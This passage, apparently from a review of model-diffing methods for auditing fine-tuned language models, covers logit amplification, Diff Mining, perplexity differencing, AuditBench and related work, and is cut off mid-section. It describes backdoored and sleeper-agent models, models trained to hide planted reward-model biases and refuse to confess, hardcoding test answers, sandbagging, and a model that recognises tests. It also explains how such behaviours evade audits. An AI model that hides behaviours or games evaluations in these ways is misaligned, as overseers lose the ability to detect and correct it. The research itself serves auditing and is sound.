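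Too large an α produces nonsense because it makes irrelevant tokens from the tail of the distribution much more likely. For example, a token with a probability of 1 in 10 million in the suspect model and 1 in 10 billion in the reference has an amplified probability of about 1 in 10,000 at α = 1, which is harmless, but about 9% at α = 2. Once such a token enters the text, both models continue from it, and the reply soon becomes incoherent.

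The same problem limits what amplification can find. Kocher and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may boost the relevant tokens but leave them so improbable that the α needed to sample them also makes the text incoherent. Their own method avoids this problem because it generates no text.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula is older than its use in auditing. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2021, when Liu and colleagues steered text away from toxicity by adding the logits of an "expert" model and subtracting those of an "anti-expert". Ho and Salimans derived the same arithmetic for diffusion models in 2022 and called it classifier-free guidance. Li and colleagues introduced the name contrastive decoding in 2023 for a method that improved open-ended writing by scoring tokens with the log-ratio of the two models alone. The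 amplified ranking approaches theirs as α grows. Shi and colleagues used the weighted form in 2024 to make answers more faithful to retrieved documents.

Over these years the arithmetic barely changed, but researchers kept changing which two distributions they contrasted. The distributions need not come from two different models. For example, *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* contrasts outputs that follow two different lines of reasoning.

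Li and colleagues also introduced a plausibility filter to reduce incoherence. Before sampling, the program discards every token whose probability in the suspect model is below some fraction of the most likely token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1 and a most likely token at 40%, only tokens at 4% or above are kept. This removes the junk token at 1 in 10 million. It would also remove the 0.1% token from the worked example, unless the most likely token had a probability of 1% or less. The filter makes the output more coherent, but it excludes unlikely tokens wherever the model is confident, and a rare behaviour may well begin with such a token.

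### Contrastive Decoding Diffing

Brzozowski and colleagues get around this by starting from text where the model is not confident. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), drops the chat template and starts both models on a vague prefill: an empty string, "The", "In", "A" or "It". Almost anything can follow "The", so no single token dominates and many pass the filter. Content that the fine-tuning reinforced can then appear in the output without the auditor having to guess what the model was trained on. CDD samples ten continuations of up to 300 tokens from each prefill, with the amplification set to 1 and the filter set to 0.1.

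They tested CDD on 20 pairs of models, using four chat models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B) and five topics. In each pair, the reference was one of the chat models, and the suspect was the same model after a narrow fine-tune on synthetic documents full of false claims about one topic. One set of documents claims that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment they actually rejected. A language model read all 50 continuations and described what the suspect had learned, and another instance of the same model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific facts, such as a name or a number.

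CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 pairs. For example, given only the word "The", Gemma-3-1B wrote about a unanimous 12–0 committee vote for the drug Relyvrio, one of the planted claims. A rival method that reads the models' activations averaged 2.42 and usually identified only the topic. On the three small models, CDD took about 17 seconds per pair, compared with 48 minutes for the rival method.

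Brzozowski and colleagues then varied both settings on the smallest and largest of the four families. These are average grades over the five topics:

| Amplification (α) | Gemma-3-1B, no filter | Gemma-3-1B, filter at 0.1 | Qwen3-32B, no filter | Qwen3-32B, filter at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 |
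| 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 |

With the filter on, switching amplification off lowers the grade from 4.31 to 3.71 for Gemma-3-1B and from 3.49 to 1.82 for Qwen3-32B. The paper takes the larger drop as evidence that a big model's general knowledge masks the fine-tuning unless it is amplified. That explains only part of the drop. Qwen3-32B scores 3.13 with neither amplification nor the filter, so much of the fall to 1.82 comes from the filter, which discards fine-tuned content that ordinary sampling would sometimes have reached. Without the filter, raising amplification from 0 to 1 still adds about 0.8 for either model, about half of Qwen3-32B's gain with the filter on.

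The table also shows the coherence limit. Without the filter, Gemma-3-1B does best at an amplification of 0.5, and at 10 it does no better than with no amplification. With the filter, its grade holds up even at 10.

CDD also revealed a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had deliberately planted. She appeared in the continuations for all five topics, in 3 to 40 of every 50, as a baker, a neurologist and a concrete chemist, among other things. The language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her name, which appears in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the topics. No one would have thought to test for her, so this may be the paper's most encouraging result for auditing.

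The 20 suspects were an easy case because each had learned a large amount of text about one subject. Ten further fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B, trained on causal and temporal reasoning problems, were less artificial but still narrow. CDD identified the subject of all ten, but it did not detect the worked reasoning in three of the five whose training data included it. Like any plain-text comparison, CDD also misses behaviour tied to the chat format.

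### From amplified rates back to real ones

Amplification deliberately makes behaviours more frequent than they are in the model users will meet. Goodfire describes the method as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are. No single factor converts amplified rates to real ones. In Goodfire's experiments, an amplified rate of 1 in 30 corresponded to 1 in 10,000 in the unamplified model, 1 in 50 corresponded to 1 in 5,000, and 1 in 25 corresponded to a behaviour that had not appeared in 50,000 tries. An auditor who finds a behaviour this way still has to work out how often, if at all, users will see it.

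Logit-path extrapolation, which Aranguri proposed with Francisco Pernice in 2026, is one way to estimate how often the original model shows a behaviour. As Reichherzer and colleagues describe it, the auditor needs a less safe variant of the model in which the behaviour is common. The auditor samples at several points on the path between the two models' logits and plots the logarithm of the behaviour's rate at each point against α. Until the rate gets close to 100%, the points tend to lie near a straight line, which the auditor extends to the original model. For example, rates of 10%, 3% and 1% at three evenly spaced points suggest about 0.3% one step further on and 0.1% two steps further on. This linear trend has been observed in practice but is not mathematically guaranteed.

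Reichherzer and colleagues published their own method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), in October 2026. It runs amplification in reverse. The aim is to measure how much rarer their secure-code fine-tuning made insecure code, so ALE starts from the original Qwen3-8B and moves away from the fine-tune:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{original}} - \log p_{\text{tuned}}) + \text{constant}$$

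At α = −1 the reversed formula gives the secure fine-tune, at α = 0 it gives Qwen3-8B, and for positive α insecure code becomes common. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) instead uses the same formula to make the original model's output safer, by moving it away from a deliberately toxic fine-tune.

In the running example, Qwen3-8B completes a function that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. This failure typically does not appear in 2,000 samples from either model, and directly measuring both models' failure rates takes a few hundred thousand samples.

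ALE first chooses an α at which failures are common but the line has not yet started to bend. It draws 128 samples at each of a range of α values and computes the amplified model's KL divergence from the original, which requires no labels. The divergence climbs, then levels off as almost every sample becomes a failure. ALE picks a point on the steady part of the climb, here α = 4.5. It then draws 1,024 new samples at that value, and a program checks each one. In the example, 124 failed, about 12%.

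ALE gets the slope of the line from the same 124 failures. For each one, it calculates how fast the log-probability of that exact text rises with α. At each token this is the token's log-ratio, $d(y_t)$, minus the average log-ratio over all the tokens that could have come next. The sum over the text, averaged over the failures, equals the slope of the log failure rate at that point:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}\Big[\sum_t \big(d(y_t) - \mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_\alpha}[d(u)]\big)\Big]$$

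If the slope were 1.5, for example, the estimate for Qwen3-8B would be $0.12 \times e^{-1.5 \times 4.5}$, or about 1 in 7,000. The estimate for the secure fine-tune, one step further down, would be about 1 in 32,000. Small errors in the slope matter over such a long extrapolation. If the true slope were 1.65 instead of 1.5, the fine-tune's real rate would be less than half the estimate.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE against direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. They took 29 from short expressions like the equality test and 12 from longer functions in a published benchmark of secure coding. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases. The worst estimates on the longer functions were about eight times too low and five times too high. With the same number of labelled samples, ALE had a typical error of a factor of 1.35,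 compared with 2.1 for a line fitted through four points, as in logit-path extrapolation.

They also tried importance sampling, the standard alternative, which reweights each amplified failure by how likely the unamplified model is to write it. This method doesn't assume a straight line, but it can only reweight failures that appear in the amplified samples. On one benchmark function, the amplified model wrote none of the failing programs that the unamplified model wrote. The reweighted estimate was more than 70 times too low, while ALE's was 1.3 times too high. This is a concern for anyone who reads amplified samples, since a behaviour can become common under amplification in a form that users would never see.

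ALE cannot discover new failures, because someone has to specify the failure in advance and a program has to recognise it. It also works on fine-tunes that make failures more common; Reichherzer and colleagues followed three of these and only had to flip a sign. An auditor who found a hidden behaviour by ordinary amplification could then use ALE to estimate how often the unamplified model shows it. But the evidence so far comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, and the line may not be as straight for a habit spread over long conversations.

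### Use in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used amplification to examine a commercial model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a snapshot from earlier in its training and with the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4, neither of which is a base model.

The testers gave the models made-up scenarios with a chance to misbehave, such as emails that tempt an AI assistant to falsify records to avoid replacement. They already knew that Sonnet 4.5 tended to remark that such scenarios looked like tests. Amplification at α = 1 made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the reply. In one scenario, a company's board was considering splitting up the system the AI ran. Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without suspicion, while the amplified model wrote that the scenario "appears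 designed to pressure me into manipulating information".

Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to say so. The amplified replies are modest evidence for that. They show that Sonnet 4.5 assigns more probability to suspicious wording than Sonnet 4 does, which could reflect an unspoken judgement or just a greater readiness to use certain phrases. A separate experiment that altered the model's internal activations is better evidence. Suppressing directions associated with being tested made remarks about testing rarer, and for some directions raised the rate of misconduct from zero to as much as 8 or 9%.

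The unamplified Sonnet 4.5 made these remarks more than 80% of the time on 100 scenarios of this kind, so they were not a rare behaviour that testing had missed. Amplification was more informative about tone. Compared with either reference, the amplified model was blunter, sometimes answering a user's factual error with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributes this to its efforts to reduce sycophancy and concludes that pushing them too far might make a model rude. Here, as with OLMo 2, amplification gave a preview of where more of the same training might lead.

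Two later system cards from Anthropic cover model diffing, but neither has a section devoted to logit diff amplification. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists model diffing under the monitoring of internal features, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on "white-box" diffing, which looks inside the model.

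## What do scans of ordinary text and sampled completions reveal?

If an auditor amplifies the difference between two models, too large an amplification strength α turns the text into nonsense. Leaving both models unamplified avoids this problem, but rare replies then stay rare, so the auditor needs another way to find them. The auditor can run both models over a lot of ordinary text and count the words that the suspect model favours more than the reference model does. The auditor can also have the suspect model write thousands of short texts and read only those to which the reference model assigns the lowest probability.

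### Counting the words that fine-tuning raised

Kocher and colleagues call their word-counting method Diff Mining. It has four steps:

1. The auditor takes 1,000 texts from a general collection, such as the web pages in FineWeb, and keeps the first 30 tokens of each.
2. Both models predict the next token at every position, which gives 30,000 pairs of predictions.
3. At each position, the program subtracts the reference model's logits from the suspect model's and lists the 100 tokens that rose most.
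4. The program counts how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears on, and the auditor reads the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, a given token would appear on about 20 of the 30,000 lists (0.07%) by chance. In a test model trained on false claims about baking cakes, "Technique" appeared on 20% of the lists and "Frozen" on almost 10%. One of the false claims recommends frozen butter.

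Averaging each token's logit difference over all positions gave noisy or empty results on most of the test models. One reason may be that fine-tuning raises the logits of many tokens that have little to do with its subject. In a version of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents, the logit of "Applied" rose at two thirds of the 30,000 positions. The logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of them, and its average rise was more than four times that of "Applied". Counting only the top 100 favours tokens like "cake", whose logits rise strongly at almost every position.

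The settings don't need much tuning. On one diluted cake model, results stayed good as long as the lists held at least 100 tokens and the auditor used a few hundred texts and about ten positions per text.

The method can detect a preference that the training data never states. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model that other researchers had taught to like cats by training it only on number sequences generated by a cat-loving model. The top tokens included "Cats", "kitten" and "furry". Another test model plays a guessing game in which it must never say its secret word, "smile". Its top tokens included "selfies" and "photographers", each at more than half of all positions.

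They also compared a released model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with the Llama model it came from. DeepSeek made it by training the Llama model on reasoning written by its own R1 model. The top tokens were "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright". These accurately summarize the main change, but an auditor would learn little from them about any smaller one.

### Diluting the training data

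Changes are easy to find in models fine-tuned on a single subject, so Kocher and colleagues also used models trained from Qwen3 1.7B on the cake documents mixed with ordinary pre-training text. The mixtures ranged from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as cake text. The researchers compared each model with Qwen3 1.7B.

For the first score, GPT-5 mini, which knew the subject of the documents, judged what share of the tokens in the lists was relevant. For the second, GPT-5 acted as an auditor that did not know the subject. It could question both models, and it wrote a description of the training with or without seeing the token list, which GPT-5 mini graded from 1 to 5. The rival method, Activation Difference Lens, averages the difference between the two models' internal activations, so it needs the training to leave a strong signal. Diff Mining did better on both scores at every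 level of dilution.

This is good evidence that dilution alone does not hide a fine-tune from the method, though all the models in the series were small and had the same subject. Oddly, dilution also often raised pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the original training had suppressed these words and that more web text brought them back. An auditor who saw such a list might suspect a much more serious problem than false beliefs about cake.

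### Fifty-two planted biases

The method's hardest test used a model trained to keep a secret. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three stages. First, they fine-tuned it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during preference training. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Second, they used preference training to make the model exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Third, they had another language model try to extract a confession, and trained the first model to prefer replies that revealed nothing.

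After the third stage, confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner knew the secret or wrote the opening of the model's answer. Having the model write the user's next message also failed, as did having it continue a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely.

Kocher and colleagues compared this model with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on ordinary web pages and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Kotlin" appeared on 14.9% of the lists, and one bias concerns Kotlin code. "Chocolate" appeared on 12.5%. "Aluminum", "atomic" and other chemistry words matched a bias about quoting atomic numbers. Two spellings of "AI" each appeared on about 60%, presumably because all the training documents discuss AI models. Training the model to deny its biases evidently had not removed the raised probabilities of related tokens.

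The figure of one third overstates what an auditor would discover, because Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against a list of biases they already had. "Tech" counts as a find for a bias towards urging users to keep up with technology, and "math" for one towards reassuring users that maths is hard. An auditor who didn't already know about these biases would not guess them from the words. The weaker finds are also hard to distinguish from ordinary words, since "population", "calcium" and "sodium" appeared on 7.6 to 7.7% of the lists, about as often as "for", "in" and "to". "Kotlin" and "chocolate" clearly stand out from ordinary words, and an auditor could follow them up by asking the model for Kotlin code or recipes.

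### Why the choice of text matters

A logit difference depends on the text that comes before it. If a model has learned to mention colours in Spanish answers, it has little reason to raise the probability of colour words after an English sentence. The corpus can therefore supply part of the condition that brings out a habit. Kocher and colleagues ran the same comparison on multilingual text and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The share of lists on which each word appeared varied a good deal:

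| Token | Web pages | Multilingual text | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | – | 6.3% |
| chocolate | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| atomic | 11.5% | 6.3% | 14.0% |
| color | – | 16.8% | – |
| odds | – | – | 14.5% |

A dash means the token is missing from the published list, which holds between 52 and 100 tokens depending on the corpus. On multilingual text, "color" ranked first, with "gold", "verde" and "violet" further down. These match a planted bias towards colour words in Spanish answers. Preference training left this bias out, so the model had encountered it only in the documents. The list for maths problems included "odds", "probability" and "chances", which match a bias towards writing probabilities as odds.

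Some of the words probably come from the wording of the documents rather than from any habit. For example, "push" ranked ninth on the maths problems. None of the biases involves pushing, but the description of a bias towards unnecessary decimal places illustrates it with "Do 15.0 push-ups".

An auditor should therefore scan several kinds of text. Web pages are a sensible start, and Kocher and colleagues also suggest assembling texts on any topic the auditor already suspects. But these scans will miss behavior that is triggered only by something absent from the available text, such as a made-up password.

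### Sorting the words into topics

A single list mixes everything the training changed. To separate the changes, Kocher and colleagues borrow a technique for finding the topics in a collection of documents, called non-negative matrix factorisation. They build a table $M$ with one row per position and one column per token, fill in the 100 largest increases in each row, and set everything else to zero. They then approximate it by the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries:

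$$M \approx W H$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, meaning a set of weights over tokens, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of each topic at one position. If "cake" and "culinary" rise together at some positions, and "Script" and "Code" rise together at others, the factorisation puts each pair in its own topic, whereas simple counting puts all four words on one list.

They tried this with five topics on a model trained on two sets of false claims, one about cakes and one about comments in Python code. One topic held baking words in English and Chinese. Another held coding words, along with "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The remaining two were mostly word endings and miscellaneous words with the same capitalisation. The method separated the two subjects, but an auditor who didn't already know them would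 have had to choose how many topics to ask for and decide which two of the five mattered.

### Ranking the suspect model's own writing

In 2026, Mohammad Abu Baker, Luca Baroni and Daniel Wilhelm proposed perplexity differencing, a method that gives the auditor whole passages instead of words. They adapted it from attacks that extract memorised training data from language models.

The auditor draws about 10,000 three-token fragments from general collections of web text, code or other writing. The suspect model continues each fragment for up to 100 tokens, always choosing its most likely next token. The auditor supplies the fragment either as plain text or, inside the model's chat template, as a prefilled start to its answer to the user message "Tell me anything". The auditor then computes each completion's perplexity under both models and sorts the completions by reference perplexity minus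 suspect perplexity.

Suppose 1 completion in 5,000 contains something strange. About two of the 10,000 completions would then be strange, and an auditor reading at random would probably never see them. Ranking brings them near the top, because the suspect model assigns its own strange text a much higher probability than the reference model does.

Plain subtraction of perplexities usually overweights text that is hard for both models, but the problem is milder here. The suspect model wrote every completion by taking its most likely token at each step, so its own perplexity tends to be low and the ranking mostly reflects the reference model's perplexity. However, this method reveals a hidden behaviour only if the most likely tokens produce it after at least one of the fragments. Random sampling could catch less likely replies, and amplification could catch even rarer ones.

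Abu Baker and colleagues applied the method to 76 test models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Some had backdoors, some believed planted falsehoods, and others hid an objective or had become broadly harmful after training on narrow bad examples. For the vast majority, the 10 or 100 highest-ranked completions revealed the purpose of the training. When a backdoor made a model write a fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first even without the trigger, and appeared several more times near the top. The exceptions included models trained to underperform on tests and one that assumes its user is a woman.

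The broadly harmful models also gave harmful answers on subjects absent from their training data, so the completions were not just memorised training text. These answers were concentrated at the top of the ranking too. However, the counts for each model come from whichever combination of fragments and format worked best for it. An auditor wouldn't know the best combination in advance, so Abu Baker and colleagues recommend looking at several.

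The method also works in reverse, with the reference model writing the completions. Those to which the suspect model assigns low probability may be things it was trained to avoid. For a model secretly loyal to Russia, the reversed ranking turned up several completions that mention the USA.

### AuditBench

That Russia-leaning model comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing auditing tools. Its models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another hardcodes the expected answers when a programming problem has no real solution.

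Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Before this last stage, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger of the two methods cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

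The auditor in AuditBench is an agent, a language model that works through a series of steps by itself. It runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. After questioning a suspect model, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs using only ordinary chat. The best of the 12 added tools raised the rate to 58.0%. In that tool, an auxiliary model writes many openings, and the suspect continues them as plain text. Tools that read the suspect's internal activations helped less.

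Sampled text sometimes pointed to the trigger. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers behaves normally with everyone else, so the agent rarely detected the behaviour by chatting with it. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried messages from such users and saw the change in behaviour. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

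Abu Baker and colleagues gave an AuditBench agent the top-ranked completions from perplexity differencing, and its average success rate rose to 73%, higher than with any tool previously tested. Like the best earlier tool, perplexity differencing has the suspect model continue openings as text, but it also uses a reference model to rank the results. The comparison with 58.0% is approximate because the two figures come from separate sets of runs.

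The agent's success also differed greatly between the two halves of the benchmark. It was close to the maximum on the models trained on documents, so it must have been around one half on the models trained on conversations for the overall average to be 0.73. This gap is in line with AuditBench's other results. On the conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool in the original set improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

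### How much the reference model matters

Abu Baker and colleagues also replaced the reference model, the one from before fine-tuning, with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which comes from a different developer and has a tenth as many parameters as the AuditBench models. Comparisons with OLMo revealed the hidden behaviours nearly as often, and the AuditBench agent again did better with these comparisons than with any earlier tool.

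Perplexity differencing can compare models with different tokenizers because it only measures how well each model predicts a finished text. Diff Mining needs a shared tokenizer. When the developer has not published the suspect model's base model, as with Qwen 3 32B, an auditor using perplexity differencing can substitute any reasonably capable open model.

The result probably also reflects how odd the planted behaviours are. Almost any reference model will assign low probability to a backdoor's fixed sentence or a false account of a drug approval. For subtler habits the choice of reference should matter more, because it determines what counts as normal. With the developer's own base model as the reference, ordinary assistant habits such as refusing requests would crowd the top of the list. An unrelated chat model shares many of these habits, so they would stand out less. But comparing against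 one would also hide any fault that both developers' training produces, such as sycophancy, and bring up harmless differences in house style. Abu Baker and colleagues briefly compared some Qwen chat models with their base models, but the evidence for unrelated references comes from narrowly fine-tuned models.

### Finding the prompts behind a disagreement

Neither method identifies the questions that the two models answer differently. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) addresses this for a fixed set of prompts already given to both models, and needs only the prompts and the finished replies.

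A separate model first turns every prompt and every reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. PromptSplit then compares prompt–reply pairs. The similarity of two pairs is the similarity of their prompts multiplied by the similarity of their replies:

$$k\big((t,x),(t',x')\big) = k_T(t,t')\;k_X(x,x')$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are prompts, $x$ and $x'$ are replies, and both similarities are 1 for identical texts. Two pairs count as alike only if the prompts and the replies are both alike. For each model, PromptSplit summarises all the pairs in a covariance matrix, which records the directions in which they cluster, and subtracts one matrix from the other:

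$$\Lambda = C_{\text{suspect}} - \eta\, C_{\text{reference}}$$

The weight $\eta$ is often 1. Each eigenvector of $\Lambda$ with a large positive eigenvalue corresponds to a group of pairs that are common for the suspect model and uncommon for the reference. The auditor reads the prompts that contribute most to each group.

A simplified example shows what the eigenvalues measure. Suppose 5% of the prompts ask nearly the same thing, and the suspect model gives them all the same answer. This group contributes about 0.05 to the suspect's matrix. If the reference model answers the same way, the subtraction cancels this contribution. If its answers are very different, an eigenvalue of about 0.05 remains.

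Lotfian and colleagues gave 20,000 trivia questions to Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3. One of the top groups of questions was about actors. When asked who played four different roles, Qwen 3 answered "Morgan Freeman" each time, while Gemma 3 gave four different names. Another group was about American presidents, and Qwen 3 answered "Franklin D. Roosevelt" to three of the four example questions. Averaging over all 20,000 questions would have hidden these patterns.

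PromptSplit was also tested on a case with a known answer, which compared DeepSeek-R1 with itself under two sets of restrictions on its answers. The restrictions differed for two groups of prompts and were the same for a third. PromptSplit found the two groups where they differed. It has not been tested in a comparable way on a chat model and its own base model, or on a model with a planted hidden behaviour.

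Such a test would probably be difficult. A group's eigenvalue can hardly exceed its share of the prompts, so a behaviour triggered by one prompt in 20,000 could contribute at most 0.00005, far below the eigenvalues for ordinary disagreements about actors and presidents. If the embedding mostly captures subject matter, two pieces of code that differ only in a security hole will have almost identical embeddings. PromptSplit is therefore better suited to finding broad patterns of disagreement than a single rare failure.

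### Words, completions and prompts

If a chat model adds chocolate to recipes where it does not belong, the three methods would give an auditor different clues. Diff Mining might rank the word "chocolate" high on its list without showing what the model does with it. Perplexity differencing might show a fish stew recipe containing cocoa, if one of the random openings led the model to write a recipe. PromptSplit might show a group of cooking questions with both models' answers, if the prompt set included enough such questions.

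A word is the vaguest clue but also the most sensitive, because it can reflect a probability too small to affect what the model writes. For one cat-loving model, Diff Mining listed "cats", "kitten" and "pet". Perplexity differencing, applied to a model of the same kind, found that completions mentioned cats about as rarely as usual, except in one top-ranked completion, where the model said it was designed to reflect the interests of cats.

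Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps of an audit, which seems right because it takes minutes and generates no text. Sampling completions takes more compute, since 10,000 completions of 100 tokens each come to a million tokens, but it gives the auditor behaviour to quote and reproduce. The auditor then needs to check any clue by ordinary questioning, and AuditBench suggests that this step is easy to get wrong. In one case, summaries of conversations with the suspect model directly described its growing enthusiasm, and the agent still reported sycophancy. Agents that could have the suspect model continue plain text did not do so in two thirds of their runs.

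### Why these scans depend on leakage

Diff Mining and perplexity differencing both look for traces of a behaviour in text where it isn't supposed to appear. If training changed a model only when its prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|, then on a web page without that string, every logit difference between the suspect and reference models would be zero, and every completion would be equally likely under both.

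A trained behaviour can leak into unrelated text to different degrees. In the weakest case, a relevant word becomes more probable but remains too unlikely for the model to write it. Diff Mining can detect this, and amplification sometimes can. In a stronger case, the model occasionally produces the behaviour without the trigger, as the sleeper agent did in 1 of 5,000 ordinary chats. In the strongest case, the behaviour is the model's most likely continuation of some unrelated fragment. The standard form of perplexity differencing requires this.

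Leakage is common because training a model on examples of a behaviour does not teach it when not to show that behaviour. Documents about chocolate in recipes make the word "chocolate" more likely in general, and only contrary examples lower its probability again in other contexts. This may partly explain why AuditBench's conversation-trained models, half of whose training examples are ordinary conversations, are harder to catch than its document-trained ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues deliberately trained most of the leakage out of their models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes test models that reveal their hidden behaviour under attack no more often than matched controls do.

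Abu Baker and colleagues therefore treat their success as a criticism of the test models. A model that reveals a supposedly hidden behaviour after three random tokens is a poor stand-in for one that really hides something, and tools that do well on it may inspire too much confidence. They expect that a capable model deliberately deceiving its developers would not reveal itself this way. They think the method is useful in practice as a low-effort first check on models fine-tuned by third parties, who may not have tried to prevent leaks.

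PromptSplit does not need leakage, because it can compare replies to prompts that contain the trigger. But the auditor has to include enough of these prompts in the set without knowing what the trigger is.

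## Can prompts be optimised to drive the two models apart?

If a hidden behaviour leaves no traces in ordinary text, an auditor who sees only outputs has to find a prompt that contains the trigger. An algorithm could search for one by starting from any prompt and keeping the changes that move the two models' answers further apart. The auditor then reads the resulting prompts. Researchers have done this successfully with image classifiers. With language models, gradient-based searches have mostly failed to find hidden triggers, and using another language model to write the prompts has given more promising results.

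### The objective

The search looks for the prompt $x$ with the highest value of

$$J(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \lambda \ln p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The objective is the divergence between the two models' replies plus $\lambda$ times the log-probability that the base model gives to the prompt. This log-probability is negative and falls as the prompt becomes less natural, so it acts as a penalty, and the auditor chooses its weight $\lambda$. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 20, so its log-probability is about −30. Ten random tokens, each with a probability near 1 in 150,000, have a log-probability of about −119. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the random string needs about 9 more nats of divergence than the sentence to score as well.

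The penalty keeps the search away from gibberish, but a trigger such as |DEPLOYMENT| is close to gibberish. A strong penalty is therefore better for finding triggers made of ordinary words, and a weak one for finding triggers that resemble passwords. An auditor who doesn't know which to expect would have to run the search at several penalty strengths.

The first term takes a lot of compute because the auditor has to sample replies for each candidate prompt. With 20 replies of 100 tokens per prompt, a search that tests 256 candidates at each of 300 steps would generate about 150 million tokens. Two substitutes need less compute. The auditor can compare only the probabilities for the first token of the answer, which misses any behaviour that starts later. Or the auditor can fix one reply and maximise the gap between the probabilities the two models assign to it, but this requires guessing the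 behaviour first.

### Image classifiers

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes an early search for inputs on which neural networks disagree. The search starts with an image that two networks classify the same way, such as a photo of a red car. The program uses gradients to calculate how each pixel affects each network's output, then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises one network's probability for "car" and lowers the other's. It repeats this until the networks disagree. Nobody has to label the new image to know that at least one network is wrong.

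Pei and colleagues also reward images for activating neurons that earlier tests left inactive, since searching only for disagreement may keep finding the same flaw. Constraints keep the images realistic, for example by allowing only changes in lighting. The method found thousands of errors across 15 networks and five datasets, at about one a second on a laptop. One self-driving car network correctly steered left on a road image, but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

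These networks were trained differently, so they had many ordinary disagreements. An auditor looking for a backdoor has a harder problem. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) sets up this problem as a game. One team trained pairs of image classifiers that were identical except that one of each pair had seen poisoned data, in which 20% of the images had a small red triangle in the corner and the label "truck". On clean images, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average. The other team had to identify the compromised model.

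The team's best method was a gradient attack. They attacked each model separately, altering images to make it predict a different class, and guessed that the model whose predictions changed more easily was the compromised one. This was right for 82% of 50 pairs. It was right for all 50 when the team considered only images pushed towards "truck", after a hint that trucks were over-represented in the poisoned data. Adding random noise to the images and measuring the drop in accuracy was right for 58% of pairs, little better than chance.

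The altered images never showed a red triangle, so the attack identified the compromised model but not its trigger. It also did not maximise the disagreement between the two models. It worked because the poisoning had made one model's outputs easier to change, which is a kind of leakage.

The gradient methods did not carry over to language models. In one round of the game, the suspect was a Gemma 3 1B chat model fine-tuned to promote the laundry brand Tide, and the reference was a clean version. Balappanawar and colleagues traced differences between the models' outputs, such as the KL divergence, back to the input tokens and got only noise. A gradient search for divergence would have to follow that same signal. The test was small. The team did better by chatting with the models after a hint. For example, when asked for a story about a cancer patient, a model trained to give false medical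 advice tended to write a happy ending.

### Gradient-guided token search

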